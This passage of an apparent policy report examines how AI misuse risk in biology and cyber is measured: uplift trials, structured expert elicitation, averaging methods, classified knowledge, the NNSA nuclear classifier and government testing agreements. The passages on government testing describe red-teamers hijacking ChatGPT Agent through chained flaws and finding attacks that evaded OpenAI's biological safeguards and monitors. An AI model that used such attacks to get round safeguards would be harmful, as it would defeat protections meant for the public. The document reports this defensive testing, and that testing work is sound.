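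Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of unhealthy cells could have given the model a lot of useful information. The novices in the computer trial who scored lower than the models did alone had a similar problem. In the laboratory, however, people who used models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. This result isn't conclusive, since people who are struggling may ask for more help, but it gives little support to the idea that using the models more would have been enough.

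A more likely difficulty is that experts write the test questions, and they know which details to include. A technician would tell the model how old the pH probe is and what liquid it has been sitting in, while a beginner would say only that the readings drift. The beginner also can't tell whether the answer is wrong, a problem Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied Cold War bioweapons programmes, describes in the Hindustan Times article.

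Poor advice and poor use of the model probably both contributed, since bad advice does most damage to people who can't recognise it. The trials can't show how much each mattered, because no laboratory group received consistently correct advice from a model. Results from such a group would show how far a novice could get if the model were always right.

### Trials with newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models give more accurate advice on these tasks than the models in the trial did. More accurate advice reduces one obstacle, but only another trial could show whether more people would finish. Active Site had scheduled a follow-up for late 2026, according to Hindustan Times.

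In a small trial of its 2026 model, Beam, Reflection AI gave novices five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Two outside specialists in that virus helped Nemesys Insights, which worked on the evaluation, write a rubric of 14 elements that a successful plan should contain. The comparison helps show what Beam's release would add when Kimi K3 is already available. It does not measure uplift over the internet, because every participant had a model. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and Reflection AI says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

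### What trials cannot reach

Novices are easy to recruit, but they may not gain the most from a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hindustan Times reports that biologists with doctorates worked faster and wrote better protocols with Anthropic's models than with the internet alone, though every protocol still contained a critical error. These errors may matter less than the improvement if a skilled person can find and correct them in the laboratory.

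Participants in Active Site's trial worked alone for eight weeks. That is long for a trial, but a determined group could take more time, recruit help or try again the following year, so these limits make the trial understate what attackers could do. The fully equipped laboratory and supplied materials have the opposite effect, because participants never had to buy equipment or avoid attention.

No published trial has shown whether models help people make a real pathogen, or make one in the quantities a weapon would require. Dangerous agents may be harder to work with than harmless stand-ins, and a trial that used them could endanger participants and break international law. To check a stand-in, Vaccaro and colleagues propose first testing whether performance on one safe task predicts performance on other safe tasks, but nobody can check whether it also predicts performance on dangerous ones.

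These gaps make a negative result particularly hard to use. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe (quoted in James Zhang, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026). A large trial can do somewhat better for one kind of person and one task by putting an upper limit on the model's effect, as Active Site's trial did with a limit of 2.62. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers claim safety only when a trial's results rule out a harmful effect of a size they specified beforehand.

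Even a well-designed trial may finish too late to inform a decision about release. Active Site finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026. By then, developers had released four new leading models with better biological abilities. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using earlier trials to estimate uplift from a new model's benchmark scores, and running a new trial only as a spot check or when the estimate crosses a set limit. This would be much faster, but it relies on a stable relationship between benchmark scores and what people achieve. The computer and laboratory trials suggest that any such relationship differs greatly between written and physical work, and there are still too few large laboratory trials to estimate it for physical work.

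## Structured estimates from panels of specialists

A trial can show what people achieve with a model, but a developer also needs to know how much harm would follow. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, asks how much more likely a major epidemic would become if a model enabled 10 per cent more science graduates to make an influenza virus. The answer depends on how many of those graduates would want to start an epidemic, whether anyone would stop them, and whether the virus would spread. No experiment can measure these things, so people have to estimate them.

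Benchmark scores leave even more for experts to estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, argues that the growing use of expert estimates is partly a way to make up for weak tests.

The simplest way to get an estimate is to ask a group of specialists in a room together, but once somebody names a figure, the others' estimates tend to drift towards it, a bias known as anchoring. A confident professor may also talk a junior colleague out of a better answer. Vague wording can also hide disagreement. Two people might agree that a model gives "meaningful uplift" when one thinks it raises an attacker's chance of success from 1 to 2 per cent and the other thinks it raises it from 1 to 30 per cent. Jackson and colleagues point out that developers' thresholds often use phrases like this without a number.

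Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining and combining specialists' numerical estimates. It can reduce these problems, though it doesn't remove them.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes its steps. Every specialist receives the same briefing material and independently writes down an estimate with reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of where the specialists agree and disagree, including the reasoning behind unusual answers. The specialists revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. Because the summary is anonymous, specialists can't tell which views come from senior colleagues. They may still move towards the middle simply because it is the middle, so final agreement doesn't prove accuracy.

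Delphi is slow and expensive. Three rounds typically take three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. A risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, involved several hundred experts over several years.

The IDEA protocol is a modified form of Delphi whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Specialists first study the question and answer it alone. They then compare and discuss their answers, without having to agree, and each gives a second estimate. An analyst combines the second estimates mathematically. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, explain that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence.

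In the full protocol, each specialist answers every question with a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and her confidence that the truth lies between the limits. For example, she might put a criminal group's chance of writing working malware at between 10 and 50 per cent, with a best guess of 25, and be 80 per cent sure of that range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends this format to reduce overconfidence.

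Neither procedure checks whether a specialist is any good at estimating. The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke published in 1991, does. The analyst adds "seed" questions whose answers she knows and the specialists don't. For each one, a specialist gives a low value that she thinks the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. If she judges her own uncertainty well, the answers to 20 seed questions should fall roughly as in the first row of this invented example:

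| | Below the low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Specialist A | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Specialist B | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

B is overconfident, because 11 of the 20 answers fell outside her ranges when only two should have. To turn this into a calibration score, the analyst compares the share of answers in each column (s) with the expected share (p):

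2 × 20 × Σ s ln(s/p)

The result is about 0.22 for A and 25.2 for B. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated person would get a result at least this large by chance. Under a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, that probability is about 0.97 for A and 0.00001 for B.

Each specialist also gets an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and her weight is her calibration score multiplied by her information score. If B's narrow ranges earn an information score of 2 and A's earn 0.5, A still receives more than 99.9 per cent of the weight because her calibration score is so much higher. The analyst can also exclude anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off.

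Cooke's method works only if the seed questions resemble the real one. An analyst could ask experts to predict the results of an unpublished laboratory trial, but nobody knows whether skill at predicting how students perform in the lab carries over to predicting terrorist attacks.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues used a simpler, related method. They used 12 questions with known answers to rank 77 respondents by how accurately they had predicted the results of Active Site's laboratory trial. The 15 most accurate respondents put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.18 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for the whole panel. That difference is small compared with the disagreement within the panel, where a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter put it at 1 per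 cent or more.

### Combining the estimates

When specialists' estimates differ widely, the method of combining them can matter more than the method of collecting them. Suppose three specialists put the annual chance of a catastrophe at 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent. The arithmetic mean is 3.7 per cent, while the median is 1 per cent.

A third option is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the analyst multiplies the three odds together and takes the cube root:

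(0.001001 × 0.010101 × 0.111111)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0104

Odds of 0.0104 correspond to a probability of about 1.03 per cent. The three methods also react differently when one specialist changes her mind:

| Three estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 1.03% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 1.3% |
| 0.001%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 0.22% |

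In the first row, the most worried specialist's estimate accounts for 90 per cent of the arithmetic mean, while the least worried specialist's estimate has almost no effect. A very low estimate has much more effect on the geometric mean, and a single estimate of zero would make it zero. The median does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are.

If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the arithmetic mean implies about 37,000 expected deaths a year and the other two methods about 10,000. A developer that had promised to act at a risk of 2 per cent would have to act if it used the arithmetic mean, but not if it used either of the other methods.

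The arithmetic mean is correct if each specialist has an equal chance of being right. With three specialists, a one-in-three chance that the true risk is 10 per cent adds 3.3 percentage points to the mean, however low the other two estimates are. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three make random errors around the same truth and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The median protects against one extreme answer, which is useful because someone who misreads a question can overestimate a tiny risk by many percentage points but can't go below zero.

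For a decision based on expected harm, the arithmetic mean is the safer default unless there is a specific reason to distrust the highest estimate. Publishing the individual estimates lets readers see how much the result depends on the averaging method.

### Estimates of biological risk

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. Fifty-nine per cent of the specialists had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the study was the largest yet of expert views on how AI might enable the use of biological weapons.

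Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then estimated it again under 13 scenarios for what AI might be able to do, some of them with safeguards added. The median specialist gave these answers:

| Scenario | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
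| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

By these figures, the safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds, leaving 0.1 of the 0.95 points. But the scenario assumes that leading models are not allowed to be open-weight. Some open-weight models already outscore individual virologists, so the estimate may be too optimistic for current conditions.

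The estimate rose slightly more in the scenario with a high score on a written test than in the one where half of non-experts could make influenza. This is odd, because the second scenario is much stronger evidence of practical danger. Some participants may have taken the test score as a sign that AI would be advancing quickly in other ways too, or the small difference may be noise. Either way, the figures are too rough to rank the two scenarios.

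Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the top virology team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio compared OpenAI's o3 with five teams of virologists and found that it had matched the best team by April 2025.

This mistake doesn't directly undermine the 1.5 per cent figure, because participants were told to assume for that question that AI had the ability. But if they meant their answers literally, their estimate should have risen to about 1.5 per cent once the condition came true. Parry and colleagues surveyed a different panel later in 2025 and still found a median of 0.3 per cent, for a slightly broader kind of outbreak that included accidents. Some of the second panel may not have known about o3's result, but the comparison still suggests that specialists' answers to a hypothetical question may not reliably predict what they will believe once the condition is met.

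In a report for GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, Righetti estimates the risk from individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. His model combines six quantities: the number of people of a given type, the share who could make the virus, the share whom others would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that the attack would start an epidemic, and the number of deaths. He based his values on past cases, interviews, comparable events in other fields and a forecasting survey.

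His main AI scenario supposes that a randomised trial has shown that AI enables a further 10 per cent of science graduates to make influenza, and that a panel like the one in RAND's planning exercise has judged AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. He therefore raises the share of graduates who could make a virus from about 1 to 11 per cent. He also doubles the number who would try each year, from 30 to 60 in every billion. A trial could support the increase in capability, but the increase in attempts is a judgment about motives.

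Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. The brackets show 90 per cent ranges:

| | Righetti, baseline | Righetti, AI scenario | Reviewers, baseline | Reviewers, AI scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of such an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

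The two sets of estimates are close, but the reviewers were assessing Righetti's report, so his numbers may have anchored theirs. The difference could still affect a decision. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths a year he estimates at roughly $100 billion, the level OpenAI's safety framework defines as severe harm. At the same value per death, the reviewers' estimate of 6,000 comes to about $50 billion, below that level.

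Righetti's central figures for deaths also appear to be medians of his simulated results, which are heavily skewed. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale), a range of 1,200 to 305,000 implies a mean about four times the median. The mean would then be close to 60,000 deaths a year, rather than 14,000, because a few very bad outcomes account for much of the expected harm.

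### Estimates of cyber risk

SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management, has tried to convert benchmark scores into estimates of damage. In its first study, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues examined one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group develops malware and installs it at a large company. Professional forecasters had put the criminals' chance of success without AI at 25 per cent.

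Specialists looked at five hacking exercises from Cybench, a public benchmark. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each exercise, they estimated the criminals' chance of success if that exercise were the hardest their AI model could solve. The specialists put it at 30 to 35 per cent with the models of early 2025, and 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

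The study was very small. Seven specialists answered every question in a two-hour online workshop, and the researchers excluded two of them for misunderstanding it. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate each time, because they saw the exercises in order of difficulty.

The specialists had split into two groups for discussion. In the published answers to the fourth exercise, three specialists in one group estimated 55, 40 and 60 per cent before the discussion and 60, 55 and 60 per cent after it. Two in the other group estimated 35 and 32 per cent before, and both estimated 33 per cent after. The estimates within each group moved closer together, while the gap between the groups' averages grew from about 18 percentage points to 25.

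The specialists who gave higher estimates thought a model able to solve hard exercises would greatly help criminals with limited technical skill. Those who gave lower estimates thought the exercises were tidy, isolated puzzles and real malware work was much messier. More exercises or more careful averaging would not settle this disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift trials instead.

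SaferAI's second study covered nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated the annual damage from each kind as:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate an attack's chance of success, the researchers divided it into steps. Specialists estimated the chance of completing each step, assuming the attacker had completed the one before, and the researchers multiplied these estimates together. The assumption matters because a model that helps with one step will often help with the next.

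The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. One scenario, ransomware against a small company, required 50 estimates from each of them, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the other eight scenarios. They had it simulate five specialists with different backgrounds, and a human specialist checked its estimates for implausible values.

Both panels estimated the ransomware scenario, so their figures can be compared directly. The AI panel's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human panel's on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied. If the AI panel's figures for attackers, attempts and damage were each half the human panel's, its total would be an eighth as large. The human panel estimated a much larger increase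 in total risk from AI than the AI panel did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

The AI panel also sometimes predicted less danger from a more capable model, which makes no sense because the more capable model could do everything the weaker one could. The human specialists made mistakes too. One gave a figure one third of the baseline, apparently because they ignored it. But the humans became less certain as the questions moved further beyond existing AI, which the AI panel did not consistently do.

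In the models, the best AI of late 2025 increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimated risk fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the AI panel giving narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the worst outcomes. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

Lorenz and Fritz found more encouraging results for AI panels on questions with known answers. Panels based on two leading models predicted other AI systems' scores on three hacking benchmarks, and their predictions had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the actual scores. However, the true score fell within the panels' stated ranges only 39 to 80 per cent of the time. Predicting a benchmark score is also much easier than predicting criminal damage.

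One advantage of AI panels is that researchers can rerun them cheaply. Lorenz and Fritz traced one disagreement between an AI panel and a human panel to an ambiguous question, and got consistent estimates after rewording the question. However, Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity, because the AI models making the estimates are built in the same way as the models whose danger they are assessing.

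### Knowing the biology and forecasting AI

A virologist may know exactly why a procedure fails without knowing how often beginners will manage it or what AI models will be able to do next year. The survey about Active Site's trial separated some of these skills. Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists what share of novices would complete the core laboratory tasks:

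| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity specialists' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, but the groups were small and none of the differences tested was statistically significant.

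The virologists' main mistake was expecting the tasks to be easy for beginners. They arguably predicted uplift itself better than the superforecasters did. Their medians imply that AI would multiply success by about 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double success, which was further from the actual result. This comparison is rough because a ratio of two medians isn't any one person's forecast.

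In the 2025 study, superforecasters and specialists both underestimated the pace of AI, expecting it to take until about 2030 to reach abilities that it soon had. For current models, a developer can avoid this problem by testing the model instead of relying on forecasts. Specialists can then answer a conditional question, such as how likely an attack would be to succeed if a beginner always received correct advice.

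Parry and colleagues asked respondents to estimate the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 if a future trial found that AI raised novices' success from 5 to 25 per cent. The median estimate was 0.7 per cent, up from 0.3. So even a fivefold increase in laboratory success would only roughly double the estimated risk, presumably because most of the obstacles to an attack lie outside the laboratory.

### The objection that the numbers are falsely precise

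Models of AI-enabled epidemics can't be checked against past events, as insurers check flood models, because no such epidemic has happened. Jackson and colleagues accept that a risk model never tested against outcomes "cannot be shown to be valid". Several participants in their workshop also doubted that adding detail would help, since a model with dozens of guessed quantities can give a false sense of accuracy.

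Earlier work on terrorism supports this worry. Righetti notes that Bunn in 2006 and Mueller in 2009 reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism despite using similar models. The formula did little to settle the matter because they disagreed about its inputs.

A developer that refuses to give a number still makes an implicit estimate when it decides whether to adopt a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and could prevent a disaster costing $10 billion. A developer that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if it would reduce the chance of disaster by less than 0.1 percentage points. If the developer writes that figure down, an outside specialist can dispute it and explain why. Murray and colleagues similarly argue that publishing their cyber estimates, though uncertain, lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

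This is a good argument for stating estimates, but they aren't accurate enough for every use. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent a year. A developer that had set its limit at 1 per cent couldn't tell from this range whether the risk was above or below it.

Comparisons between options can be more reliable than estimates of total damage. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models may produce very different figures for annual damage but the same ranking of safeguards. For example, if an analyst overestimates the number of attackers tenfold, the estimated benefits of two safeguards that each stop a fixed share of attacks will both be ten times too high, and their ranking will not change.

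A low total is much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Analysts have time to study only some of the possible attacks, so their total leaves out the harm from the rest. SaferAI's nine scenarios, for instance, exclude entirely new kinds of attack that AI might make possible, because there are no past attacks from which to estimate a baseline.

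## Classified knowledge, criminal law and dangerous findings

Specialists who disagree about an estimate can make progress only if they are free to explain their reasons, and nuclear weapons designers often aren't, because those reasons are classified. Testing whether a model will generate child sexual abuse material can be a crime, because the test may produce the material. In other fields the test is legal, but publishing the result could help an attacker.

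### Why a verdict can reveal a secret

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, until the government declassifies it. Government specialists may discuss it only with people who have a security clearance and need the information for their work, and most employees of an AI company meet neither condition.

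An expert who grades answers without explaining the grades can still reveal classified information. Suppose the correct liquid for storing a pH probe were classified. A technician who marked "distilled water" wrong and "salt solution" right would give the secret away. Repeated grading increases the risk, because ten yes-or-no grades can distinguish between 1,024 (2^10) possibilities. A developer that submitted enough variations of an answer could work out part of the secret from the grades.

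A government can reveal less classified information by giving one overall rating for a large batch of answers. The developer then learns that its model has a problem but not which answers to fix.

Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argue that governments lack information too, because they don't have the companies' technical knowledge or records of suspicious users. They propose joint teams whose members are cleared to see both sides' information.

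They also suggest that companies have retreated from safety commitments partly because they lack classified data. They give no evidence for this, and commercial pressure seems at least as likely a cause. Their February complaint that companies publish tests on pandemics but not on chemical weapons is now out of date, because Anthropic's June report on Mythos 5 included findings from chemistry specialists.

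### The nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, gave Anthropic some useful knowledge without revealing the secrets behind it. According to Anthropic, its partnership with the NNSA began in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. They used the results to write a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation concerns weapons development and not energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it with Anthropic.

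Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones. Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations and NNSA had to protect its secrets, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic generated these from examples NNSA provided, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

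In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. These figures also reveal the make-up of the test. All the errors were missed concerning prompts, so if s is the share of prompts that were concerning:

0.052 × s = 0.038, so s ≈ 0.73

Nearly three-quarters of the 300 prompts were therefore concerning, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones. Even if the prompts were a random sample of real conversations, no false alarms in 80 trials would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4 per cent, by the rule of three.

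Even a low false-alarm rate matters in real use because nearly all conversations are harmless. Suppose 100,000 people discuss nuclear topics and ten of them want help with a weapon. A classifier with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would flag about 1,000 innocent people along with nine or ten of those who want a weapon.

Anthropic was already running the classifier on some of Claude's traffic when it announced the project, which Axios covered in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (21 August 2025). When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

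The arrangement gave Anthropic the specialists' conclusions without all of their reasons. Its staff can recognise the patterns on the list, but they may not recognise the danger if an attacker takes an approach that NNSA did not anticipate. The classifier is also a safeguard, not a measurement of risk. Anthropic's post does not report what the red-teamers concluded about how much Claude could help someone build a weapon.

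### Testing agreements with governments

The US institute now known as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. It later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. They are voluntary, as are the 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

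OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes in unusual detail what such agreements can involve. In July 2025, US CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. Its team found two security flaws but at first thought that other protections made them useless to an attacker. The team then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Discovering the attack required knowledge of both ordinary hacking and AI systems.

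The UK's AI Security Institute began working on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI gave it helpful-only models, unreleased versions of the safeguards and access to the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The company switched off some protections so testers could examine the others separately. The two teams met about once a week. The institute filed more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining its classifiers.

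This access let the testers find weaknesses that an ordinary attacker probably would not. By the end of the most intensive period, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that worked on every kind of forbidden request and evaded all the safeguards. Their search also set off many alerts, which would probably have got a real attacker banned. This is OpenAI's own account, though the company reports that the institute also considered the safeguards substantially stronger.

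The American arrangements have since become more secretive. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets the National Security Agency decide which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models", which developers can voluntarily submit for government review before release, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The order also calls for a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Budd (2026).

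That month, officials told the institute to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo. By late 2026, the institute had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

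Britain's access has also become less certain. In September 2026, the US administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the AI Security Institute until American authorities had reviewed them. *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* (Business Standard) reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

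The British government says the institute continues to work closely with both companies. The request is for American review to come first, so it may only delay British testing. But testing before release sometimes lasts only about a week, as it did when SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, so a week's delay could use up all the time available. Since the agreements are voluntary, the institute cannot insist.

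### Child sexual abuse material

A tester who asks an image generator for sexual images of children may commit a crime if its safeguards fail. In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 criminalises making indecent photographs of children, including computer-generated images that look like photographs.

US federal law forbids knowingly possessing a computer-generated image that is indistinguishable from one of a real child in sexually explicit conduct. It provides a defence for someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. This might protect someone who came across an image by accident, but it is little use to a developer that wants to run thousands of tests.

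Developers therefore use substitute tests. NIST suggests testing whether a model can generate explicit videos of adults, as partial evidence of whether it could generate them of children. A model that can't produce explicit images of adults probably can't produce them of children either. A model that can, and that can also depict children in ordinary scenes, may be able to combine the two.

The adult test measures ability but provides little evidence about safeguards, because a company may deliberately allow adult content while blocking anything involving children. One partial solution is to disconnect the image generator. Child-protection specialists could then write requests in the coded language that offenders use, and the developer could check whether its filters stop those requests before they reach the generator. This would produce no images, but the developer would not learn what the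 generator would have produced from any request that got through.

Developers can also remove known abuse images from the training data, a step NIST lists among its example safeguards. This reduces the danger, but a model may still learn to combine lawful material in unlawful ways.

In November 2025, the UK government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise chosen AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for this material. The amendment also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Testers are protected only once the provision is in force and ministers have authorised them, and the ordinary offences still apply to everyone else.

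Britain's proposal permitted testing but did not require it, and the children's charity NSPCC argued that testing should be compulsory. The United States had no equivalent federal scheme for authorising testers at the time.

### What a specialist's report can contain

An information hazard is a true finding whose spread could enable harm. If a virologist reports that a model solved a problem that usually stops beginners, a beginner who reads her report may learn which problem to ask the model about. Her employer, the developer and the government therefore have to decide how much she writes down and who reads it.

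NIST recommends publishing a good deal, with exceptions:

| Material | What NIST suggests sharing | What it suggests withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of a model | Methods and results, from before and after release | Details that would endanger the public |
| Safeguards | What they are and where they apply | Details that would make them ineffective |
| Threat profiles | Information for other companies and the public | Classified or highly sensitive details |
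| Human baselines | Experts' backgrounds, instructions and time allowed | Sensitive details of the tasks |
| Cases of misuse | Verified reports, for incident databases and other developers | Details whose risks outweigh the benefits of disclosure |

For chemical and biological risks, NIST advises weighing each measurement's scientific value against what it would reveal. It also warns that pieces of information that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. For instance, one report might name the stage of a project at which a model helped, while another lists the laboratory techniques tested. A reader with both might work out which technique the model made easier.

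Other laws can restrict who reads a report. NIST points to export controls and rules on biological research that someone could misuse. Under US export rules, showing controlled technical data to a foreign colleague in the same office can count as an export. Before a specialist writes up her findings, a developer with international staff may therefore have to decide who can legally read them.

A common-sense approach is to give different audiences different versions of the findings. The public version of the virologist's report might say that the model gave useful help in 7 of 40 attempts at a difficult laboratory task, and that specialists without it succeeded in 3 of 40. The developer's safety team would also get the transcripts to help it improve the safeguards. A government agency might receive a third version explaining why the task mattered to a particular group. Readers of the public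 version would learn how large the effect was but would have to trust the virologist's choice of task.

The American institute and the company Scale AI took a similar approach with DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that someone could ask for good or bad reasons. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI published the overall findings but withheld the data so that models couldn't learn the answers in advance. The best models answered about 67 per cent of the questions correctly, and they usually answered even when they had identified a possible harmful use. Outsiders can compare the models' scores but can't easily judge whether the questions resemble what an attacker would need to know.

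A company that decides case by case what to disclose can withhold whatever embarrasses it. In comments on NIST's first draft, Jonas Schuett and colleagues at GovAI recommended that developers say in advance what they will share, with whom, and what they will withhold. They also wanted companies to report some information directly to the government. An advance policy would let outsiders see when a company had departed from its own rules, though it would not make secret findings public.

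### Secrecy and the ability to check

Secrecy is easy to justify for individual findings. If a report ranks models by how much they help with an attack, attackers can use it to choose a model, and nobody can withdraw it once it has spread. According to Gizmodo, the order to pause the American institute's reports came amid concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Secrecy can also improve the tests, because specialists can use classified information and developers may be more willing to hand over models without safeguards.

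Openness matters because secret evaluations can be wrong without anyone noticing. Several published evaluations have contained mistakes, ambiguous questions or statistics that support weaker conclusions than they seem to, and outsiders could find these problems only because the researchers had described their work. Secrecy also makes political interference harder to detect. Critics told the Associated Press that officials close to the White House could alter or play down the institute's findings to please the technology industry. The article does not report that this has happened, but if the institute publishes nothing, outsiders have little to compare an altered finding with.

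A confidentiality agreement kept the microbiologist David Relman from naming the company whose chatbot had alarmed him. If he had named it, attackers would have known which chatbot to try, but legislators would also have known which company to question.

Testers can keep a software flaw private until the developer fixes it, then publish it. The American institute told OpenAI privately about the weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed them, and the public learned about them two months after the testing, when the description was of little use to an attacker. Delay doesn't protect against misuse of biological knowledge in the same way, because a developer can train its model to withhold a dangerous technique, but the technique still works. If the model is open-weight, the developer also can't recall existing copies.

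Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules of testing than for dangerous results. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Some of these documents may contain sensitive thresholds or methods. But disclosing which agency makes the final decision, how long a review lasts and whether a developer can appeal would surely not help anyone build a weapon.

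### The legal risks of independent testing

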